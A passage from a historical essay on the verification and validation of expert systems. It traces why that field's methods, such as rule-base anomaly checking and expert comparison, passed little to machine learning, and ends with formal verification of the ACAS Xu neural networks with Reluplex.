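| 1988–92 | about 125 papers in five workshops | Cambridge, 1991 |
| 1993 | at least 22 papers | Palma de Mallorca |
| 1995 | no figure | Chambéry |
| 1997 | 10 papers | Leuven, 35 people |
| 1998 | 8 papers | extra workshop in Trento |
| 1999 | no figure | Oslo, 30 people |

The AAAI figures alone exaggerate the decline, because some of the work was appearing elsewhere. The extra European workshop was part of a conference on knowledge representation, and its papers are in CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *1998 European Workshop on Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*. Frans Coenen and Barry Eaglestone ran another workshop that summer on problems common to databases and expert systems. For the 1999 conference of the Florida AI Research Society, AAAI (1999) lists seven papers with "validation" or "verification" in their titles,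 almost as many papers as the whole AAAI workshop had the year before.

The symposium in Oslo did not look like the last of its kind either. Thirty people came from ten countries. That was five fewer people than in Leuven, but a drop of five means little in a group that small. Coenen reports general agreement that the next symposium should be in Germany in 2001 and the following one in Poland in 2003. *Validation and verification of knowledge-based systems* (Coenen, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2000), a journal article on the meeting, still describes plans for 2001 as under way.

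Neither meeting seems to have taken place. The publication index dblp's page for the series, *European Symposium on Validation and Verification of Knowledge Based Systems (EUROVAV)*, lists a volume for each of the five symposia and for the Trento workshop, but nothing after 1999. A meeting without published proceedings could be missing from the index, but every earlier EUROVAV symposium had a volume, so a later one probably would have had one too.

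The journal article has 15 authors, half the number of people who attended the symposium. In a community that small, a series of meetings can end because two or three organizers have taken on other work, even without a general loss of interest.

### The argument over scope

At the end of the Oslo meeting, Coenen proposed that EUROVAV should cover the verification and validation of all AI systems. He suggested adding intelligent agents, which are programs that pursue goals with some independence, and case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Most delegates agreed. Rik Gerrits, whose Dutch company was developing a rule checker for a commercial package, wanted instead to narrow the scope to "true" work on knowledge-based systems.

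Gerrits had a reasonable case. The program in Oslo already included talks on merging databases, handling customers' letters at British Telecom and the philosophy of knowledge. Anomaly checkers had made progress because researchers could agree on what a rule was and when two rules conflicted. People who study agents, databases and collections of cases share no such definitions, so they would have found it harder to test one another's results.

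The poor reputation of expert systems gave a reason to widen the symposium's scope. Antoni Ligęza, who hoped to "loosen the tight corset of verification", told the meeting that people trusted database technology but not expert systems. If he was right, a symposium restricted to expert systems had a shrinking audience.

In practice, the field's scope had been widening for years. The AAAI list for 1993 includes papers on case-based reasoning and multi-agent systems, and the 1997 list includes one on checking probabilistic knowledge bases. So the end of the field can't be blamed on researchers who cared only about if-then rules.

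But they widened it toward neighboring subjects, above all databases. Coenen and colleagues write that a main theme of the symposium was how the field's know-how might affect other disciplines, and three of the four talks they group under "the wider picture" were about databases. None of the talks they describe was about checking a neural network. The closest were two on KRUSTWorks, a set of tools from Aberdeen that used examples with known answers to find faulty rules and suggest repairs. This is a kind of learning from data, but the result was still a rule base that a person could read. As far as the two reports show, nobody proposed including machine learning.

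### What two later reviews found

Feras Batarseh and Avelino Gonzalez reviewed the field in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems: A Reassessment of the Field*, which appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2015. They wrote that the subject had lost importance over the previous decade and that research had "reduced drastically". Gonzalez had worked with Abel and Knauf on choosing test cases since the 1990s, so he had seen the decline as a researcher in the field.

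They name "persistent software challenges and failures" as one of the main causes, yet they write that most researchers consider rigorous verification and validation the only way to eliminate these failures. If so, the failures should have increased the demand for checking. Perhaps they mean that the failures discredited expert systems and so reduced interest in checking them. They add that the industry still lacked rigorous validation methods, much as NASA's survey had found more than twenty years earlier.

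Batarseh, Freeman and Huang published a broader review, *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, in 2021. "Assurance" is their general term for checking that an AI system's results are valid, explainable and fair. They searched journals, conference proceedings, books, dissertations and industry papers for "assurance", "validation", "verification" and "testing" in combination with nine branches of AI, from expert systems to deep learning, and added topics such as data bias and explainable AI. Their table lists more than 200 works, mostly from 1985 to 2021, and assigns each to one branch.

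Forty of these works concern knowledge-based systems:

| 1985–89 | 1990–94 | 1995–99 | 2000–04 | 2005–09 | 2010–14 | 2015–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The two most recent works are both by Batarseh and Gonzalez. By contrast, the table has about 60 works on explainable AI, all but one from 2018 or later. The busiest five years in the table for work on knowledge-based systems are 1995 to 1999, although the review places the main period of that work before the early 1990s. The numbers fell after 2000, but a small amount of research continued for about a decade after the meetings ended.

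These numbers come from a sample that is probably unrepresentative. Only eight of the 40 works date from 1988 to 1992, when the AAAI workshops alone produced about 125 papers, and the table does not attribute any of the eight to those workshops. The table includes one paper from EUROVAV. Proceedings distributed mainly to attendees are hard to find thirty years later, so a search like this will miss much of what the field produced at its height. Batarseh and colleagues also do not explain how they chose which search results to exclude. One entry is a 1996 report on quality control in an international study of school mathematics and science, which had little to do with AI.

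They also scored each work out of ten, with one point for each feature it had, such as a formal method, a large data set or a real application. No work on knowledge-based systems scored more than seven. The 1987 paper in which O'Keefe, Balci and Smith proposed the paired t-test scored three. Part of the gap between this work and work on learned models comes from the choice of features, since a checker that reads only the rules doesn't need a large data set. A reader who chose what to read by score would start with work on learned models.

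The review's trend lines are the weakest part of its evidence. Batarseh and colleagues fitted a line to the number of papers in each of 11 branches and extended it into the future. They report a p-value for each line, the probability of finding a trend at least that strong by chance if there were none. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. The lowest of the 11 is 0.15, for reinforcement learning, and the p-value for knowledge-based systems is 0.97. Even explainable AI, which went from one paper to about 60, has a p-value of 0.44.

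Such high values do not mean that nothing changed. The trend lines are probably straight, as is usual, and a straight line suits a subject that grows or shrinks steadily, but this one rose and then fell. Suppose a topic has 2, 6, 10, 6 and 2 papers in five successive periods. The best straight line through these numbers is flat, because the rise and the fall cancel out. The lines therefore cannot show when research on expert systems declined or how fast, and they cannot support a forecast. The simple counts are more informative, despite the problems with the sample.

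### How much forgetting is normal

A count of papers shows when people stopped writing about a subject, but not whether later researchers still read the old work. Citations would be better evidence of that, but Batarseh and colleagues decided against using them because publishers index papers so inconsistently that many citation counts were missing.

Even complete figures would need a baseline, since researchers in any field leave most old papers uncited. Fast growth in a field explains some of this neglect, because it makes old papers a small share of the literature. Batarseh and colleagues cite a report that the number of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, increased more than twentyfold between 2010 and 2019. That is about 39% a year. If a literature always grew at this rate, papers more than ten years old would make up less than 4% of the total, and papers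 more than twenty years old little more than 0.1%. Authors who chose their references at random would almost never cite anything from the 1980s.

The true percentages must be higher, because the site grew partly as researchers became more likely to post their papers there. Authors also do not choose references at random, and they may cite a famous old paper for decades. Still, a machine-learning paper with no references to expert systems is unremarkable by itself. To show that later researchers neglected this literature in particular, someone would have to compare it with other AI research of the same age, such as early work on decision trees, and find that it received fewer citations than expected for its size.

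The counts also don't show whether a subject failed or researchers considered it finished. After a European workshop in 1994, Preece described the checking of rule bases for anomalies as reasonably mature, and none of the talks there dealt with it directly. In a talk in Oslo five years later, according to Coenen and colleagues, Coenen presumed that many of the field's techniques had already moved from research into something like the mainstream. The evidence from developers does not support him, but researchers may have run out of new problems in anomaly checking well before most developers had tried a checker. With the method finished and few people using it, nobody would have had much reason to organize another symposium.

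The counts also don't show what happened to the people. The Oslo article had among its authors university lecturers, an engineer at the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, a researcher at a certification company and the developers of a commercial rule checker. They still knew how to check a rule base after the meetings stopped, and some were in a position to teach it or sell it.

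## Careers and funding: community turnover and the AI winter as explanations

Community turnover and the stigma of the AI winter are two explanations for why specialists like those who met in Oslo passed so little on to machine-learning researchers. The two explanations are easy to confuse because they cover the same years, but they predict different behavior.

If turnover caused the break, the specialists moved to other subjects, and machine learning recruited people who had trained elsewhere and never heard of the old work. If stigma caused it, people knew the work but avoided being associated with it. Some would have continued it under a new name, and others would have left relevant expert-system papers uncited. Researchers who changed fields are a good test because they knew the old literature. If someone who once built rule checkers cites the old papers when writing about neural networks,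 that is evidence against stigma.

### Where ten specialists went

The ten researchers below all worked on checking expert systems in the 1980s or 1990s.

| Researcher | Work on checking | Later subjects | Connection with learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preece | COVER, experiments with checkers | Decisions shared by people and machines | Applied V&V to them in 2018 |
| Menzies | Testing models against known cases | Predicting software faults from data | Surveyed V&V for AI in 2005 |
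| Rushby | Quality of AI software | Formal verification of critical systems | Wrote on autonomous systems in 2020 |
| Vanthienen | Decision tables | Decision tables for business rules | Made tables from neural networks in 2003 |
| Gonzalez | Choosing test cases | Simulation | Taught Batarseh, who surveyed AI assurance in 2021 |
| Coenen | Rule bases and databases | Data mining | Worked on learning methods themselves |
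| Van Harmelen | Formal specification | Ontologies for the web | Later studied systems that combine learning and reasoning |
| Antoniou | Anomalies in rules with exceptions | Rules with exceptions, ontologies for the web | None prominent |
| Rousset | COVADIS, repair of faulty rule bases | Data integration, ontologies | None prominent |
| Vermesan | Certification | Unclear | Unclear |

Most of them did change subjects, as the turnover explanation predicts, but usually to related ones. Van Harmelen and Antoniou wrote a textbook together, *A Semantic Web Primer* (2004), about giving web pages machine-readable definitions, a task that requires much of the same logic as a rule base. Coenen reports that in Oslo he had discussed how methods for checking rule bases might apply to databases. He then took up data mining, the automatic search for patterns in databases, which is a form of machine learning.

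Several of them also took an interest in checking what a machine had learned. In 2003 Vanthienen and three colleagues, led by Bart Baesens, extracted rules from neural networks trained on credit data and arranged them in decision tables, so that a credit manager could see why the network would refuse an applicant. Menzies and Charles Pecheur wrote *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (2005), a survey whose subjects include systems that adapt while in use. Rushby spent much of the intervening time on formal verification, then returned to AI to work on assuring autonomous systems whose perception relies on machine learning.

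Preece is the clearest case of continuity. In 2018 Preece and colleagues applied verification and validation to models that help public bodies make decisions, in a paper sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence. They divided what such a system has to cope with into four kinds of case. Suppose a city trains a model to predict which buildings its fire inspectors should visit first:

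- Known knowns are buildings like those in the training data. Developers can test the model on these, which the paper counts as verification.
- Known unknowns are new buildings that the model ought to be able to handle. Testing these predictions is validation, and the inspectors' findings ultimately show whether they were right.
- Unknown knowns are facts that an inspector has and the model lacks, for example that a building is now empty. Here the city has to validate the inspector and the model together.
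- Unknown unknowns are dangers that neither would recognize, such as a new building material that burns in an unfamiliar way.

Preece and colleagues also recall that developers in the 1980s linked explanation with checking. A trace of how a program reached its answer helped developers find bugs, while a reason for the answer helped users decide whether to trust it. The paper applies the same distinction to neural networks.

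This scheme includes none of Preece's own tools, with no search for anomalies and nothing resembling COVER. The paper cites O'Keefe and O'Leary's 1993 survey for the observation that AI software is too complex for traditional verification methods. Preece therefore brought machine learning a pair of definitions, a way of thinking about users and a warning. A reader unfamiliar with expert systems could have learned from the paper what to ask about a model, but not how people had found faults in rule bases.

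These careers are evidence against the simplest turnover explanation, that everyone who knew the methods left research. They are also evidence against stigma as an explanation, at least among the specialists, since Preece openly cited the old literature in a paper with military sponsors. But a list of well-known names overrepresents people who stayed in research and kept publishing. It leaves out the engineers who ran checkers at Boeing or Lockheed and may have spent the rest of their careers on conventional software.

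### Where machine-learning researchers came from

The other half of the turnover explanation is where the newcomers came from. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, trace the revival of neural networks to a group of biologists, physicists and computer scientists that formed after a meeting in California in 1979. The historian Thomas Haigh adds, in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), that David Rumelhart, one of its leaders, worked in a psychology department, and that Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later leaders of the field, had trained in engineering as well as computer science. Researchers in pattern recognition had long formed a largely separate community, often in engineering schools. The IBM group that developed statistical speech recognition did not regard its work as AI.

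Cardon and colleagues mapped the division using 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" from Web of Science, a citation database. They identified the 100 authors whom these publications cite most and linked two authors if the same publications regularly cite both. An algorithm for finding closely linked groups then split the network in two. One part contains the founders of symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit symbols and rules, and the main contributors to expert systems. The other contains Rumelhart, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, who developed other methods of machine learning.

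This is what turnover would produce, but the network records only which authors appear together in reference lists, not who trained whom or who worked in the same building. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is on the symbolic side although he was one of symbolic AI's fiercest critics, presumably because the same papers cite both him and the people he attacked. Tom Mitchell is on the other side, although his early work on learning, from 1977, involved searching through explicit hypotheses. Specialists in V&V are unlikely to be among the 100 most cited authors on either side, so the network cannot show whether anyone in machine learning read them.

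Cardon and colleagues also compared 65,522 publications on symbolic subjects, including expert systems, with 106,278 on neural networks. Counting cited publications, they found that symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s and neural networks from the mid-1990s. Yet they describe 1995 to 2007 as hard years for neural networks, with little funding and many rejected papers. Later citations may account for part of neural networks' apparent lead in those years, since a paper from 1997 can have received most of its citations in the 2010s. The search terms also leave out support-vector machines, the learning method then in fashion. The crossover therefore dates the shift in attention only roughly.

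Researchers from the two communities sometimes worked at the same institution. When Haigh visited the AI group at Manchester University as a student in 1994, two of its seven members worked on neural networks. During the interview they argued with a colleague so devoted to logic that he wanted AI to stand for "automated inference". AT&T's Bell Laboratories, where KB-Reducer was developed, also had both kinds of researcher. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues there published a neural network that read handwritten zip codes. Researchers at either place could have discussed what a rule checker could offer a neural network. If they did, little seems to have come of it, so lack of contact can't be the whole explanation.

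At a conference in 2012, one of Hinton's students presented a neural network that misclassified about 17% of the images in a competition, compared with about 27% for the best rival systems. An anonymous computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the student did not even understand some of the audience's questions, and that about ten years of refinement by specialists suddenly seemed worthless. The story was probably exaggerated in retelling, since it makes the student sound like a teenager. But it suggests that newcomers ignored what vision specialists knew, even though they had entered the specialists' field and won their competition, and they had far less reason to look up a literature on if-then rules.

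The difference in numbers may matter more than anyone's attitude. *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (Borges and Cajueiro, 2023) covers 168,757 papers from 25 journals and conferences, with 225,825 different author names. If all thirty people from Oslo had moved into machine learning, they would have made up about one in 7,500 of those names. Some authors appear under several spellings, so the number of people is lower, but thirty would be hard to notice even among a tenth as many. A small group, such as Hinton's in 2006, can still influence a large field if it has a result that everyone needs. The V&V specialists had no comparable result, because there was little evidence that their methods worked even on rule bases.

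### How deep the slump was

Popular histories usually describe two AI winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in 1987. Haigh disputes the first, arguing that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s. SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Cardon and colleagues accept the earlier winter and point to canceled projects, such as the robot Shakey, which lost its military funding. Both can be right, because famous laboratories may lose contracts while the number of researchers elsewhere grows.

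Haigh has no doubt that the second AI winter happened, and calls it a two-decade slump in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned the program's best-known project, a self-driving military vehicle, and it later redirected its computing research toward high-performance numerical work. Companies that had bought expert-system software found they had to hire more experts to maintain it. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining expert systems in 1989, and few other companies could afford as many.

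At its peak in the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of digitized English texts. Both then fell steeply, and "expert systems" fell faster. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. These figures measure what people wrote about, which may have little to do with how much research they did.

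Attendance at AI conferences is a more direct measure of research activity. According to *Between the Booms*, combined attendance dropped sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. But by 1984 the AAAI conference had begun to resemble a trade show, with new companies appearing everywhere and a frantic job market. Many of the people who stopped coming were probably salespeople, recruiters and investors, so the number of researchers would have fallen less than attendance.

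Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers. A 1991 model curriculum from the ACM and another professional society made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student, but allotted them only nine hours of lectures. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump may have been mainly American and British.

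Research grants did become harder to win, which reduced the opportunities for graduate students and recent PhDs. In a small specialty like V&V, that may have done more damage than the loss of a few professors, because a professor who keeps a post but cannot fund students can publish for twenty years without training anyone to continue the work.

### Who avoided the words

The stigma explanation fits a famous scenario that Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who created XCON) imagined at the AAAI conference in 1984, a collapse in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". People quote this as if it described what happened, but he was speaking before the collapse and called the scenario unlikely.

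Most of the evidence for the prediction comes from later accounts. In 2005 John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they feared looking like dreamers. Haigh writes that some corporate AI groups survived under other names, and that programs that would have been called expert systems in the 1980s were called "business logic" in the 1990s. Both accounts are plausible, but neither comes from someone who changed a title to protect a grant.

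The change of name could have harmed V&V even if nobody was ashamed of the old one. A programmer who joined a bank in 1998 to maintain its business logic would have had no reason to look for papers on "knowledge-based systems". The programmer might have spent weeks searching by hand for contradictions in the bank's rules that COVER could have found.

Counting words in titles cannot show who was avoiding them. At the 1983 AAAI conference, during the boom, only six of the 19 applications in the expert systems category had "expert" in the title. Researchers also had ordinary reasons to prefer "knowledge-based system", which covers programs that do not imitate any particular specialist. V&V specialists used "knowledge-based system" from their first workshops until the last symposium in 1999, so they did not try to disguise their subject. In the 1980s, "expert systems" itself often served as a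 less controversial name for AI.

The most direct testimony about stigma concerns neural networks, not expert systems. The computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that, until 2010, anyone who admitted to working on neural networks could not publish a paper, and that colleagues had to force themselves to have lunch with LeCun when he visited. Cardon and colleagues also report that Rumelhart's group called its 1986 volumes *Parallel Distributed Processing* to avoid the bad reputation of "connectionism", the older name for the approach. Symbolic AI researchers were responsible for much of that reputation. Their leading laboratories had received 75% of the AI research money from ARPA (as DARPA was then called) and the US Air Force between 1964 and 1974, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published an influential attack on simple neural networks in 1969.

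Neural network researchers therefore had their own reasons to dislike expert systems. Hinton said in a 2017 interview that people who believed thoughts were symbolic expressions had "made a huge mistake". Someone with this view would probably not have looked for useful ideas in the expert-system literature even if the industry had prospered. Missing citations alone don't show whether researchers rejected the symbolic approach, were embarrassed by the AI winter, or didn't know the literature.

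In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to join its program committee, but few were interested. Their reasons are similarly unclear. Haigh mentions both the lingering stigma of AI and the dominance of symbolic methods at such meetings. By then the specialists also had a larger conference of their own, where colleagues would read their work. To separate these motives, a historian would need drafts, referees' reports or letters in which somebody advised an author to remove a reference to expert systems.

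Ligęza's remark in Oslo about distrust of expert systems is at least a first-hand observation from the time, though it concerns users and customers. The specialists reacted to this poor reputation by changing what they studied rather than renaming it.

### Did the research peak before or after the market?

Research on V&V grew and peaked after the commercial decline of expert systems had begun, which suggests that the AI winter did not directly end it. Conference attendance peaked in 1986, and the market for the specialized computers on which many expert systems ran collapsed in 1987. The AAAI workshops on V&V began in 1988, and most major AI conferences were still holding a V&V workshop in 1994, according to Preece. The busiest years in Batarseh and colleagues' sample came later still.

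Borges and Cajueiro appear to offer a third date. Their statistical model groups words into topics and estimates each topic's share of each paper. Expert systems reached 17.42% of publications in the 1990s and have since fallen to about 1.53%. But only one of their 25 journals and conferences goes back before 1990, so the data could hardly have shown a peak in the 1980s. Two of the journals, *Expert Systems with Applications* and *Knowledge-Based Systems*, probably account for much of the 1990s figure, while the main AAAI conference is included only from 2008. The fall in percentage also does not establish that researchers wrote fewer papers on expert systems, since the number would have stayed the same if the total number of papers grew about elevenfold.

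Research on checking expert systems could be expected to lag behind the market, because a company has to build a system before anyone can worry about its faults, and systems from the boom were still running in the 1990s. NASA, the nuclear industry and the European Commission had also started long projects that did not depend on AI companies' share prices. Some of the disappointment may have helped too, since a manager whose system had given bad advice had a reason to pay for testing.

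The winter could still have harmed the field slowly. Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research* that a bust affects research funding and research trends as well as commercial investment. A student who decided against a doctorate on expert systems in 1990 would have been missing from the workshops of the mid-1990s, roughly when the AAAI series began to shrink. In Europe, one of the last large projects, Safe-KBS, finished in 1998, a year before the last symposium. Its partners had supplied the host and several of the speakers in Oslo, so the end of its funding may have affected the next meeting more than the general reputation of AI did. Without records of grants and doctoral students, this explanation remains a guess, but it fits the dates better than people suddenly leaving the subject in 1987.

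If the winter acted slowly, the two explanations would also partly overlap, because less money meant fewer students, which left nobody to replace the specialists who changed subjects. But when money and students returned to AI in the 2010s, research on V&V for expert systems did not recover. The new students learned about neural networks from people who had worked on neural networks. Turnover explains this better than stigma does, because by then the students knew too little about rule checkers to be put off by their reputation.

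## The argument from correctness: meeting a specification or generalizing from data

A machine-learning researcher who knew rule checkers well might still have had a good reason to ignore them. V&V specialists called a program correct if it met its specification, whereas machine-learning researchers wanted a program that generalized from its training data. If methods for checking a program against a specification can't show whether it generalizes, we don't need careers or reputations to explain why machine learning didn't adopt them.

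### Two definitions of a correct program

Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, gives the usual definition for conventional software. Engineers write down what must be true before the program runs, ψ, and what must be true when it finishes, φ. The program is correct if, whenever ψ holds at the start, it finishes in a state where φ holds. For a program that computes an output f(x) from an input x, this becomes

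for every x in D: φ(x, f(x)) is true,

where D is the set of permitted inputs. One bad output anywhere in D makes the program incorrect, however unlikely the input is.

Under the statistical definition, a program is correct to within ε if its probability of error on an input drawn from a given distribution is at most ε. Developers cannot observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from a sample and attach a confidence, 1 − δ, to the result.

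In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) built a mathematical theory of learning on this idea. He assumed that some program f gives the right answers and that examples occur naturally with frequencies the learner does not know. A class of programs is learnable if an algorithm can, in feasible time, produce a good approximation g to any f in the class. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, g must answer yes in all but at most 1/h of the cases where f does, weighted by how often they occur. For h = 100, this means at least a 99% chance of missing at most 1% of the yes cases. In the basic version g may never wrongly answer yes, but Valiant also described a version that allows both kinds of error.

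He used an urn of marbles to explain why this is achievable. If the urn contains S kinds of marble, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to find, with probability above 1 − 1/h, kinds that make up all but 1/h of the marbles. For ten kinds and h = 100, that is 2,921 draws. The learner may miss some kinds, but those are probably too rare to matter much.

Valiant accepted that g has to agree with f only on nearly all "natural" inputs, and called g's behavior on unnatural ones irrelevant. But for someone checking a rule base, a strange but permitted combination of inputs is a likely place to find an unnoticed fault.

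Yet Valiant cited the expert systems DENDRAL and MYCIN as evidence that simple logical statements joined by "and", "or" and "not" were a good start for representing knowledge. His learner could also question an "oracle", which in a real system might be a human expert. The programs it learned could look much like rule bases, even though his theory set a different standard for them.

### A million loan applicants

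Suppose a bank's loan system takes 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which allows 2^20 = 1,048,576 different applicants. The bank wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of the decisions are wrong. It draws applicants independently at random, asks a loan officer to judge each decision, and finds no errors. If the true failure rate were ε, the probability of n such tests without a failure would be

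(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn).

For ε = 0.001, the right-hand side falls to 5% when n = ln(20)/0.001, or about 2,996. At one minute per judgment, the loan officer needs about 50 hours. The number of tests needed does not depend on the number of inputs, so 2,996 tests would also be enough for a system with 40 inputs and about 1.1 trillion possible applicants.

Now suppose that the system fails on 524 of the 1,048,576 applicants, all equally likely. Its failure rate is about 0.05%, so the bank's claim is true. The system passes the test with probability

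(1 − 524/1,048,576)^2,996 ≈ 0.22.

If the system passes the test, the bank has found none of the 524 failures. If it does not pass, the bank has usually found only one or two. The failures may also have a common cause. For example, a single bad rule with eleven conditions would affect 2^9 = 512 applicants, who share eleven characteristics and would have good reason to complain of discrimination.

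A computer that takes a millisecond per decision can run every case in less than 20 minutes, but the loan officer would need almost nine working years to judge the results. The bank therefore has to write down a property that a program can check, such as "nobody with a past default gets a loan". Running every case then reveals every violation of that property, but no other faults. A system that also refuses everyone who has recently moved house will pass if nobody wrote a property about that. With 40 inputs, the run would take about 35 years, so the bank would need a mathematical proof instead.

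A different weakness of the random test is that its result applies only to applicants like those the bank drew. Suppose a bad rule affects only seasonal workers, who make up one in 100,000 of a city's applicants. The system would pass the test there about 97% of the time. If the bank then used the system in a farming district where 2% of applicants are seasonal workers, the failure rate would be 20 times the bank's limit.

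### Why verification might not apply to learned models

The case against transferring V&V to machine learning is that verification compares a program with a specification, but developers use machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify, so there is nothing to compare a learned model with.

Goodloe observes that people often recommend machine learning for this situation. His example is a program that identifies birds in photographs, whose developers may have many gigabytes of pictures, but nobody knows how to write a specification of a hummingbird that a program could check. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) reports similar views from a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. It describes deep learning as a new kind of programming, in which data replace an analytical description of the task, and lists specifications that are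 "inherently difficult to pin down" among the reasons why many established software methods do not directly apply. One of the workshop's participants, Tim Menzies, had studied the testing of expert systems in the 1990s.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each of them is only partly true.

### Expert systems had few specifications either

Expert systems often lacked the specifications that are supposed to distinguish them from learned models. Half the systems in NASA's survey had no documented requirements, and Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, had already written of such documents for AI software that "generally there aren't any". He pointed out that failures might therefore go unnoticed. Almost any diagnosis can look reasonable until somebody performs an autopsy or takes the engine apart. He also quoted Green and Keyes, who described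 a vicious circle in which nobody required V&V of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody knew how because nobody had done it.

Some researchers thought that AI should stop trying to write specifications. *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, a 1986 report by Partridge and Wilks, argued against the ideal of specifying a problem completely, proving the method correct and then verifying the program. Their main example was natural language. No matter how someone defines the set of meaningful sentences, speakers will produce a meaningful sentence outside it, so a complete specification is impossible even in principle. They wanted developers to run a program, understand what it did, debug it and edit it, and judge the result by its "adequacy" instead of its correctness. A sentence may have several meanings that are more or less adequate in a given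 context, so there is no single right answer to test for.

Partridge and Wilks admitted that a disciplined version of this approach was "not close at hand", and complained that the simpler kinds of expert system were spreading the specification ideal within AI. The dispute therefore began inside AI, before machine learning displaced rules. *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?* (Partridge, 2010), which summarizes an exchange first printed in 1990, reports the opposite view, held by the computer scientist Roger Needham. He compared AI with chemical engineering, found no real differences, and thought researchers should get on with the engineering and worry less about foundations. The comparison is useful because engineers can set a maximum pressure for a reactor without being able to predict everything that happens inside it.

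Rushby proposed something similar for AI. He separated service requirements, such as input formats and processing speed, from competence requirements. Developers could specify service requirements as they would for any other program. He divided competence requirements into desired and minimum ones, a distinction Preece later applied to loading vehicles. The desired level may be no more precise than "as well as the factory's experts", but developers can sometimes state the minimum exactly.

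Rushby's own example was AALPS, a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. When crews drop equipment by parachute, they move heavy loads inside the aircraft, which must stay balanced at every stage. A separate program can calculate the aircraft's center of gravity at each step of a plan and reject any plan that puts it outside the limits. This check doesn't use the rules that produced the plan, so it would work equally well on a plan from a neural network.

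A few tools for expert systems could check such limits in advance. Preece describes a part of Lockheed's EVA that tried to prove a rule base would never violate conditions its developers had written. These conditions were partial specifications, and nobody had to define a perfect answer to write them.

### Experts as the standard

To test whether a system had reached the desired level of competence, developers usually had to compare it with people. Rushby describes an evaluation of MYCIN in which specialists judged recommendations from the program and from nine people, ranging from students to faculty members. The specialists did not know which recommendations were MYCIN's. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations and 62.5% of the best-scoring person's. Eight specialists each judged ten cases, so the difference was two judgments out of 80.

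This procedure uses the statistical definition. The evaluators took a sample of cases, compared the answers with a human standard and calculated a percentage. Machine-learning researchers do the same with a held-out test set labeled by experts, although they normally use far more cases. A developer who moved from expert systems to machine learning could have kept the same idea of a good result.

Rushby also knew that experts could be a poor standard. He reported work by the psychologists Dawes and Corrigan on predicting students' grades at the University of Oregon, and complained that AI researchers knew little about such studies. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual grades, where 1 is a perfect match.

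| Method of prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Expert judges | 0.37 |
| Linear formula fitted to the judges' predictions | 0.43 |
| Linear formula with equal weights | 0.60 |
| Linear formula fitted to the actual grades | 0.69 |

A formula that imitated the judges outperformed them, probably because it applied their policy more consistently. The formula fitted to actual grades did best, but an evaluation based on agreement with the judges would have counted many of its improvements as errors. Rushby suggested using such formulas to set a minimum standard, since there was little point in a complex expert system that could not clearly beat one. Where real outcomes are available, these results are a good argument for learning from data, and they appeared in a report on the quality of expert systems.

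### Neural networks with a specification

The other premise, that learned models perform tasks nobody can specify, is false for ACAS Xu, which warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers first computed the advice from an explicit mathematical model and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. To save memory, they then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. They already knew a great deal about what the networks' answers should be.

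The designers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the bank's formula, that many independent encounters without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about two in a million. But the networks accept continuous values for distance, speed and angle, so there are infinitely many possible encounters, and dangerous ones could lie between the simulated points.

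In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to cover all of them. Each network has 300 units that compute max(0, z), passing on positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. Once we fix which units pass their numbers on, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic.

A network with two units illustrates the method. It takes an input x between 0 and 1, computes a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − 2x), and outputs y = a + b. To prove that y never exceeds 1, consider two cases:

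1. If x is at least 0.5, then b is 0 and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1.
2. If x is below 0.5, then a is 0 and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

Two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs, but with 300 units there are up to 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property, and if none exists, the property holds. During the search, it lets some units be temporarily inconsistent with their inputs while it adjusts the numbers, and it splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also uses what it has already established to narrow the range of the remaining units. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

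| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
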